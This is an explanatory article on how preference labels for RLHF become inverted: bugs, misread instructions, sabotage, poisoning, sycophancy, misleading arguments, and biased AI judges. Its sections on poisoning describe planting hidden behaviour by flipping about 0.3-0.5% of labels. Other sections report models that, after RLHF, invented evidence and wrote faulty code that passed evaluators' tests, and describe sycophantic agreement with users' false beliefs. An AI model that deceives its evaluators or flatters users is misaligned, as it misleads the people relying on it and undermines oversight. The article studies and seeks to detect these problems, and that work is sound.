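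$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. High-scoring continuations become more likely than before, and low-scoring ones less likely.

A bug introduced during a code rewrite reversed the sign of the reward. According to the researchers, this alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training favored low-scoring text that was still natural. In the formula, this amounts to replacing $r$ with $-r$. Suppose two continuations are equally likely before training and their scores differ by $2\beta$. Correct training makes the better one 7.4 times as likely as the worse one, and the bug reverses that ratio.

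A bug in OpenAI's code flipped the sign of the reward used to fine-tune GPT-2. OpenAI had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the reward model gave it very low scores, which the bug turned into high rewards. GPT-2 soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a safeguard like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which would have let any labeler stop the training.

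Inverting every label in a dataset would have much the same effect, because swapping the winner and loser in every pair reverses every difference between the learned scores. The trained model's outputs would be fluent but consistently bad, so a total inversion is at least easy to spot by reading a few of them.

### Misunderstood instructions

No published study seems to measure how often labelers read a scale backwards, for example by taking 1 as the worst rank when it is the best. The closest measurements concern inconsistency, which is a different problem.

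In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, people who follow a stable preference 80% of the time and contradict it otherwise would agree with themselves at this rate. But someone who used the scale backwards both times would look just as consistent as someone who used it correctly. The researchers also removed 151 of 972 judgments, about 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. Attention checks may not catch someone who reads carefully but reports the answer the wrong way round.

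Ghafouri and colleagues similarly argue that annotators can interpret vague criteria differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Each can be perfectly consistent and still measure something other than what the developer intended. To detect this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend comparing groups of annotators statistically or asking annotators how they understood the criteria.

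OpenAI's 2019 project provides the best-documented case of labelers following an unintended rule. In a second task, labelers chose the best summary of a news article or a Reddit post. The instructions told them to penalize inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues compared human-written summaries with the first three sentences of the text, copied word for word. A majority of three labelers preferred the copy for 89% of the news articles and 97% of the Reddit posts. The researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

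A large share of these labels may have been inverted relative to the researchers' standard, though many were defensible under the written instructions because a copied sentence is usually accurate. OpenAI suspected that labelers wanted to work fast and followed a simple rule of selecting summaries that copied the text. The trained models learned to copy too. The main one copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news.

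Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often two people picked the same one of four options, which would happen 25% of the time by chance:

| Who was compared | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

For happy continuations, labelers agreed with the researchers more often than with one another. Careless but unbiased work would produce this pattern, because two labelers who both make random errors agree less often than one of them agrees with a careful researcher. For summaries, labelers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a rule that the researchers didn't use. The comparison is only suggestive, since the researchers labeled just 100 queries and the figures involving them have a margin of error of about five percentage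 points.

The errors were hard to correct in time because the project typically trained on new labels within about 30 minutes of receiving them. By the time the labeling company identified a poor worker, the project might already have trained the reward model on that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches would be better. They also proposed asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary, since people who disagree about which summary is best may still accept each other's criticisms.

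Lack of training probably contributes to such misunderstandings. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, and 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those with a set time for each task, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. These are self-reports, gathered partly by a union that campaigns for better conditions, and they cover many kinds of data work. Such conditions make errors more likely, but the survey doesn't show how many labels were wrong, let alone inverted. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) lists poorly defined guidelines, complex tasks and unsuitable evaluators among the main causes of systematic inconsistency. However, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* suggests that precisely worded instructions, several examples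 and trained annotators would only partly stop people from letting a general impression affect how they judge specific errors.

Written reasons can help reviewers find inverted labels, as GPT-4's critiques helped Argilla. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each pair and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. If someone praises response A but their label favors response B, a reviewer can see that something went wrong. The developers also kept only the three labels that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those differed widely. This would usually remove the label of a single person who had the scale backwards, but it would fail if most of the labelers on a pair had misread the instructions in the same way.

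### A contractor who picked the worst response

There is little evidence that paid labelers deliberately invert labels. In the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) quotes a contractor who had helped train models for various AI companies. The contractor described choosing outputs at random or purposely choosing the worst one to sabotage the models. The article doesn't say that OpenAI was one of those companies.

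This is one anonymous account, with no labels to check it against and no indication of how often the contractor did either thing. The contractor might be exaggerating an act of protest or mistaken about which responses were worst. The account makes it plausible that some labelers invert labels on purpose, but it isn't enough to estimate how many do.

The mix of sabotage and guessing matters for detection. Suppose the contractor sabotaged 30% of the pairs, always identifying the worse response correctly, and guessed on the rest. The labels would be right 35% of the time. Reversing them all would raise this to 65%, but each label would carry only about 0.07 bits of information, compared with 0.53 for a labeler who is wrong 90% of the time. A thorough saboteur has to read both responses and judge them well, so their labels are more informative once reversed.

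The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating responses. That is probably right if the saboteur inverts labels indiscriminately. If one of 300 equally productive labelers inverts every label, the flip rate is 0.33%. When the others prefer the better response 90% of the time, the margin a reward model learns falls only from 2.20 to 2.17.

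### How few poisoned labels can matter

Similarly small shares can have large effects when an attacker chooses the labels. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on safety in reward models, summarizes two experiments in which researchers "poisoned" training data, meaning they altered it to change how the trained model behaves. Pathmanathan and colleagues planted hidden harmful behavior in models trained with DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the data. Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels, which would be about 480 pairs in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF.

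*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes further results from PoisonBench, a set of tests for such attacks. The effect on a model grew log-linearly with the poisoned share. If that means the effect rises with the logarithm of the share, going from 0.1% to 1% adds as much as going from 1% to 10%, so the first few poisoned labels have the most effect per label. The paper also describes an attack that made models write longer answers with little harm to their behavior on other prompts. A developer who checked only overall quality could miss such a change.

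Models can tolerate many random flips, because correct labels on similar pairs counteract them. Poisoned labels all train the model toward the same behavior, and correct labels do little to counteract them if few involve that behavior.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on whether the attacker can flip existing labels or only add new pairs. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Nika and colleagues proved that an attacker who can only add pairs may need a large number of them. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, steered models toward a chosen behavior by flipping a small, selected set of existing labels. Flipping has an advantage partly because it removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, whereas adding a wrong label only cancels one correct label.

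The attackers in such studies select labels for their effect on training. A contractor who labels pairs as they arrive usually can't do that, and would know little about how the labels are used. The figures of 0.3% and 0.5% therefore describe what a well-informed attacker could achieve under experimental conditions, and a disgruntled worker with the same share of the labels might not have a comparable effect.

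## Do labelers prefer confident answers that are wrong?

People sometimes prefer a confident or agreeable answer that is wrong, but they rarely do so in more than half of cases. A bias inverts labels only on pairs where labelers choose the worse response more often than the better one. If a confident tone lowers their accuracy from 80% to 60%, training still pushes the model in the right direction, but more weakly, whereas at 40% it teaches the model to prefer the worse response on those pairs.

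Correcting such an inversion also requires a way to find the affected pairs. Suppose each pair contains a confident and a hesitant response, and labelers are right 90% of the time when the confident one is better but only 40% of the time when it is worse. An analyst who can see the tone but doesn't know which response is better can't tell these cases apart. Reversing every label would help only if the confident response were better in fewer than 20% of the pairs.

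### Answers that agree with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people reward it. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowd workers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed. To make the agreeing response persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five people judged each pair without internet access.

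The workers usually preferred the correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions, so their labels were noisy overall but not inverted. It may have helped that they didn't hold the false beliefs themselves.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the labeler's choice with the others held constant. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. A response that endorses a user's false belief matches the user's views but is less truthful, so the estimates don't show which response labelers prefer when the user is wrong.

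*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, comes closer to an answer. It sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets of human choices: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. An AI grader judged whether the user's claims were valid and flagged responses that failed to challenge a claim in need of correction or strongly challenged a valid one.

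In most pairs, both responses had the same flag. The 50% test applies to the remaining pairs, in which only one response made the mistake. The rates that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report imply that labelers chose the faulty response this often:

| Dataset | Only one response wrongly agreed | Only one response wrongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
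| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, labelers chose a response that wrongly agreed with the user more often than not. These results come from about 2,700 and 2,500 pairs, respectively, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The same labelers usually rejected a response that wrongly disagreed. A general preference for agreement would explain both results, because it produces correct labels when the user is right and inverted labels when the user is wrong.

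The inversion is slight, however. A labeler who is right 42% of the time provides only about 0.02 bits of information per label, so reversing these labels would recover very little. Some of the labels counted as wrong may also be correct by a broader standard, since a response can endorse a false claim and still be the more helpful of the two.

The grader is another source of uncertainty. It matched human judgments on about 92% of 299 test items, but AI graders often disagreed about the real data. On pairs that three graders judged, the default grader flagged 42% of responses for wrong agreement and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 31%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.39 and 0.52.

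The preference for agreement was stronger when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. The winning response was more agreeable than the loser 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. Leaving out ties, voters must have picked the more agreeable response at least 62% of the time. Not all of these votes were necessarily mistakes, because the more agreeable response may have been a gentle correction and the other a blunt one. When users with invalid claims seemed open to correction, votes favored the less agreeable response by 3.5 points. In Community Alignment, annotators also slightly favored the less agreeable response to invalid moral claims.

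Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preference data doesn't uniformly reward flattery. Across all pairs, the preferred response was the more agreeable one only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets.

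### Factual errors in a confident tone

A confident tone can keep labelers from noticing mistakes. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers instructed chatbots to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowd workers marked the answers that contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. Leaving out answers in which the chatbot refused, they found these error rates:

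| Tone of the answers | Rate according to crowd workers | Rate according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported fewer errors in the assertive answers, although those answers contained more. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what they were testing.

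Crowd workers gave more assertive answers higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but the experiment didn't measure how often people choose a wrong confident answer over a correct cautious one. In an extreme case, suppose a labeler always picks the more assertive answer, and errors occur independently at the rates the researchers found. When only one of the two answers contains an error, the labeler will pick the faulty one about 70% of the time. Real labelers also consider other qualities, and the cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

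Direct comparisons have found weaker effects. In the Elo comparison described earlier, crowd workers rated short correct answers almost the same as short answers with several major errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, and people preferred ChatGPT's answers over human ones 39% of the time. The 39% covers both correct and incorrect answers, so we can't tell from it how often people chose an incorrect one.

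### Persuasive arguments under a time limit

In one experiment, people judging well-argued answers did worse than chance. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages. The model picked one of two possible answers to each question and argued for it. They hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

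The researchers compared judgments of the models' output before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried one reward model that imitated people's judgments on that task and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
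| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rates of 65% and 70% for wrong answers don't by themselves show inversion, because an evaluator who approved everything would approve 100% of wrong answers, and those verdicts would carry no information. The overall error rate is a better test, and it exceeds 50% in only one of the three cases. In that case, reversing every verdict would have made 58.5% of them right. With 250 questions, evaluators who were guessing would rarely have done so badly.

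After training, the models were better at defending wrong answers. They invented or cherry-picked evidence and argued more consistently. Some of their faulty programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator had written.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup may have caused much of this effect. The training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the text. When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or repeat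 the human evaluations.

This objection is about how the model came to produce misleading arguments, not whether people believed them. The human results still suggest that people with too little time can do worse than chance when a wrong answer is argued well. But they are weak evidence that this happens often in ordinary preference data, where perhaps few responses are that misleading.

### How reward models strengthen the bias

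Optimizing against a reward model can amplify labelers' slight preference for a wrong response. Suppose labelers choose a response that wrongly agrees with the user over a better one 58% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits this rate exactly will score the wrong response 0.32 points higher. Labelers choose the better response 42% of the time, but a program that always selects the higher-scoring response will never choose it. In the RLHF formula given earlier, with $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.32 points multiplies the wrong response's probability relative to the better one by about 25.

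Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic response above a correction with no explanation. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time. The researchers didn't ask people to judge the corrections without explanations, so the 95% can't be compared with human choices.

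They also had the reward model choose the best of 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, meaning those Claude 2 considered most likely to be true, about 75% of the reward model's choices were sycophantic, compared with 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred truthful responses. Some of these failures may therefore reflect false beliefs that the reward model shared with Claude 2.

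Reward models can also favor long or heavily formatted answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on correct and incorrect responses, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the "hard" pairs, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. For example, one reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

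Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best overall score, scored only 46.6% on hard pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Liu and colleagues report this figure as an average across state-of-the-art reward models, but it belongs to this model alone. In math and code, it scored only 28.4% and 30.7%, so style was systematically leading it to the wrong answer. Thirteen of the top twenty models scored below 50% on hard pairs.

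Reversing the model's rankings would still usually make them worse, because it was right 89% of the time when the more elaborate response was correct. Given the model's overall accuracy, reversing its ranking of every pair whose responses differ in style would help only if the more elaborate response were correct in fewer than 8% of those pairs.

Newer reward models are largely free of this bias, at least on RM-Bench. One *Skywork-Reward-V2* model scored 86.5% on hard pairs, and another version of it scored 93.5%. Both versions are built on Llama 3.1 8B, as the 2024 model was, so most of the improvement must come from how the developers trained them. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), the version that scored 86.5% also led RewardBench 2, a more general test.

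Not every recent model does as well. The smallest in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored only 54.8% on hard pairs. Even a score below 50% wouldn't prove that people prefer elaborate wrong answers, because reward models can also learn to favor style from AI judges' labels.

User ratings can also encourage sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. The company believed that this signal and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

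Chandna and colleagues stress that optimizing for user feedback differs from optimizing for the judgments of hired annotators. A user who rates an answer to their own question may be rating how pleasant it is to be agreed with. We can't tell from the GPT-4o episode whether user preferences were inverted by the 50% test, because thumbs-up ratings apply to single responses and OpenAI didn't publish how often users favored the worse of two responses.

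### Why agreement doesn't reveal the problem

When most labelers make the same mistake, their agreement makes the label look reliable. Suppose each labeler has a 70% chance of choosing a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy correct one. Three independent labelers will agree on 37% of such pairs, and their unanimous choice will be wrong 93% of the time. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels to clean the data would therefore raise the share of inverted labels on these pairs from 70% to 93%.

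Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the preferences of more people as one way to improve a reward model, but this works only on pairs where each person is more likely to be right than wrong. On pairs where each person is more likely to be wrong, adding labelers makes the shared inversion worse. A careful person who checked the facts would often disagree with the majority on those pairs and could look unreliable.

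Audits that rely on reward models can also miss the inversion. Yeh and colleagues audited HH-RLHF with eight reward models, including one from the Eurus family. That family's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 40.2% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. If labelers had chosen an elaborate wrong answer, such a model would more often than not have scored it above the correct one, matching the label. Finding this kind of inversion requires evidence that doesn't share the bias, such as gold questions that test for it.

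### Do experts, time and sources help?

Careful checking can find many errors that ordinary labelers miss. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports that the researchers, checking assertive answers themselves, found factual errors at about eleven times the rate crowd workers did. More time also seems to help. In the reading task Wen and colleagues used, the accepted answers came from three to five people who had no time limit. Evaluators with three minutes disagreed with those answers more than 40% of the time, even before RLHF made the arguments more persuasive. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

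However, access to sources isn't enough if labelers don't use them. The crowd workers who missed most errors in assertive answers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for examining a pair of answers for several kinds of error, so they had little incentive to investigate each claim.

Even skilled evaluators who try hard can misjudge answers. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run the code, spent about nine of their ten minutes on each program, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict. They still misjudged 45.7% of the programs written after RLHF. The tests that determined whether a program was correct were much more thorough than the programmers' own checks, averaging 34 per problem. Better tests would probably have helped these evaluators more than additional effort.

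None of these experiments randomly gave some labelers more time, expertise or access to sources than others, so they can't show how much each would reduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that who the annotators are and how they are asked to judge also matter. They recommend using more representative groups of annotators and checking whether agreement is rewarded when the user needs correcting. About half the time, annotators in Community Alignment chose the response that wrongly agreed with the user, both overall and in the English-language examples, compared with 58% of the time in HH-RLHF. The two datasets also contain different kinds of conversations, which may explain part of the gap.

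## What happens when labelers let an AI choose?

Labelers sometimes use a chatbot to do their work, though no published study seems to measure how often they let one choose between two responses. Current chatbots usually pick the better response, so copying them inverts labels only on certain kinds of pairs. A more general danger is that several labelers copy the same chatbot mistake and outvote careful colleagues.

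### How many labelers use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) studied workers who summarized texts on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid jobs. It estimated from their keystrokes and wording that 33–46% had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

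More recent estimates differ widely between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected AI use if someone both copied text out of the survey and pasted outside text into it, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some accounts may have been working together.

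Estimates vary even for Prolific alone. None of Xu and Malkin's participants there admitted to using AI, but Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite another survey in which 34% did. In their own survey of researchers, 44 of 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing had noticed AI-generated ones. That figure doesn't measure what share of workers used AI, and some of the other 56 researchers may have received AI-generated answers without noticing.

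People hired specifically to train AI systems also use AI for their work. In September 2026, Cox reported that several contractors working to improve OpenAI's models, a job that involves rating and critiquing ChatGPT's responses, had been fired for using AI. One contractor said that people are let go for it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have done it. Cox doesn't report how many contractors were dismissed, or whether they had used AI to choose between responses or only to write the comments.

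Other contractors review the work for signs of AI, such as repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast completion. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers should judge the overall pattern and not reveal what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use. The document also forbids GPTZero and other AI-text detectors because they are unreliable. Even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag many people. If 8% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest, it would flag 720 people who used AI and 460 who didn't.

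### Why a click leaves so little evidence

Most of these signs exist only in written work. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. A click on one of two responses has no wording or punctuation to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) that detectors built for text are poorly suited to such labels.

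A labeler can show a chatbot a screenshot of the pair and click on the chatbot's choice without copying any text. The labeling software might record that they left the page, but people do that for many reasons. In Xu and Malkin's data, checking for frequent tab-switching missed many suspected AI users and flagged many other people. Speed wasn't a reliable sign either. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

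Labelers who use AI to write their comments may not use it to make their choices. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question that tested whether people had understood a paragraph. Three current chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. Many of the suspected AI users had probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest without reading. A dismissed contractor's labels could therefore be an AI's choices, their own judgments or guesses.

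Zhang and colleagues propose a test that needs only the labels. The developer asks a chatbot to label the same pairs, then checks whether labelers agree with one another more than the chatbot's labels would explain. Suppose the chatbot picks response A on 100 pairs but is wrong on 20 of them. Two careful labelers, each independently right 90% of the time, would each pick B on about 26 of the 100. They would both pick B on about 17, compared with about 7 if their choices were unrelated. A labeler who copies the chatbot never picks B on these pairs, so their labels add no information beyond the chatbot's and they score about zero.

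A person who guesses also scores about zero, so the test identifies uninformative labels but not their cause. The test works less well if the labeler consulted a chatbot that makes different mistakes from the developer's chatbot. Zhang and colleagues tried the test on real datasets with simulated cheaters, and it was more robust than the alternatives they tried. They warn that detecting someone who judges a pair before deciding whether to use the AI's answer may require many known correct answers.

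### How accurate are AI judges?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges, including several released in 2026. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers in areas such as math and coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%. The weakest judge, the small model Qwen 3 8B, was right 64.5% of the time. On MT-Bench, which compares judges' choices with human preferences, the judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time, excluding ties, about as often as two people agree with each other.

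Current AI judges are probably more accurate than crowdworkers on questions with checkable answers. No recent study seems to have had both groups label the same preference pairs, but crowdworkers did so poorly in the 2023 Elo comparison that copying a strong chatbot would likely have improved their labels. If the developer wants to know what people like, however, a copied label doesn't show that, even if it is accurate by some other standard.

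AI judges are much less accurate on unclear cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), several recent models classified about 97% of items correctly overall but only 60–75% of the ambiguous ones. These errors aren't necessarily inversions. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models choose the more relevant of two search passages. The models seldom preferred the less relevant passage, but they called 24% to 45% of pairs a tie, and a labeler who gets that answer but has to pick a side can only guess.

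None of the 21 judges fell below chance on a whole benchmark, so any inversions must be confined to particular kinds of pairs.

### Position and length

Position bias is a tendency to favor a response because it appears first, or because it appears second. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge picks the same response both times. Norman and colleagues found that the win rate for one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instead reports that three smaller models gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs when the order was reversed.

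The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the same model's verdict depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality.

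On pairs like those 794, the judge is always wrong when the better response comes first and always right when it comes second. If the order is random, half of these labels are inverted, and reversing them all would gain nothing. A fixed order is worse. If the software always shows an older model's response first, the labels will favor the newer model on close pairs whether or not it did better. The remedy is to ask in both orders and treat contradictory answers as a tie. Careful researchers do this, but a labeler in a hurry is unlikely to.

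Length bias, a preference for longer responses regardless of their quality, now seems small. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, and it was less than 0.011 for all 21 judges. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer response won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. Some of that advantage may not be bias, since longer responses can be better.

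These averages don't rule out inversions on pairs where the wrong answer is longer, such as the hard RM-Bench pairs that many reward models misjudged.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favor its own responses. It is harder to measure than position bias because those responses may really be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one could correctly prefer its own responses every time.

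One solution is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen rated them more favorably than the other judges did. In *UDA* (2025), which used general chatbot prompts, this bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own answers. Neither comparison shows which judge was right.

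*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers and selected pairs in which either the judge's own response or another model's was correct, but not both. When its own response was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred it 86% of the time on math problems and 73% on factual questions, so it chose the correct response at most 14% and 27% of the time, far below chance.

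Reversing the judge's votes for its own answers would still be a mistake. When it preferred its own math answer in these pairs, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. The inverted labels were concentrated on problems it had failed to solve, and a developer can't identify those problems without knowing the answers.

This is probably because a model that gets a problem wrong makes the same error when it checks the answer. If so, the pairs most at risk are those where one response contains a mistake the judge would make itself, whichever model wrote the response. Chen and colleagues found that having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced the bias. Their main judges date from 2024, so these rates may be too high for current models.

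### Three copies of one opinion

Majority voting protects against individual errors only if labelers make them independently. Suppose five people label a pair, and three of them ask the same chatbot and copy its choice. Those three votes decide the majority, so the final label is exactly as accurate as the chatbot, however careful the other two people are.

The table compares this with five people who work independently, for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time:

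| Accuracy of each person working alone | Majority of five independent people | Majority when three copy the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 94% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

Copying the chatbot's choice helps if the labelers are inaccurate and hurts if they are accurate. When three of five labelers copy, the other two can't outvote them, even if they are careful. On pairs where a bias makes the chatbot right only 14% of the time, so is the majority. Four honest labelers, by contrast, can outvote one saboteur, like the contractor who picked the worst responses. If only two of the five copy, and everyone including the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the majority is still right about 97% of the time.

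How often most labelers on a pair copy a chatbot depends steeply on how common the practice is. If labelers independently used the same chatbot for their choices at the rates Xu and Malkin found for written answers, at least three of five would copy it on 0.5% of pairs on Prolific and 97% on MTurk. The actual rates for choices could be much higher or lower than those for written answers. Labelers who used different chatbots might still make many of the same mistakes, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of AI judges tend to be wrong on the same cases.

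A narrow vote can be a sign that the label is wrong. When the chatbot is wrong and the two careful people are each right 90% of the time, the vote splits three to two in 81% of cases. A developer could correct many of these wrong labels by sending pairs with narrow votes to an expert.

AI labels can improve a dataset when the developer knows which ones they are. *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM* (2024) added AI labels to existing crowdsourced ones and found that the combined labels were better than either set alone. But when several labelers secretly copy the same AI, one opinion is counted several times, and a method that judges labelers by their agreement may rate the copiers as more reliable than careful people who disagree with them.

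## How does the Dawid–Skene method find a labeler who is reliably wrong?

The Dawid–Skene method estimates each labeler's accuracy from how often labelers agree with one another, without needing any correct answers. Someone who is reliably wrong disagrees with accurate labelers more often than a guesser would, so the method can identify that person and reverse their labels. It needs several labels on each pair and a record of who gave them. It also assumes that labelers make mistakes independently. When several labelers copy the same source, it can rate them as more accurate than people who judged for themselves.

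### The 1979 model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates individual error rates in patient records when the patient's true answer isn't available. In its model, every item has a true answer that nobody sees. Each labeler has a table of error rates, the same for every item, that gives the chance of each possible label for each true answer. For a given true answer, labelers' mistakes are independent of each other.

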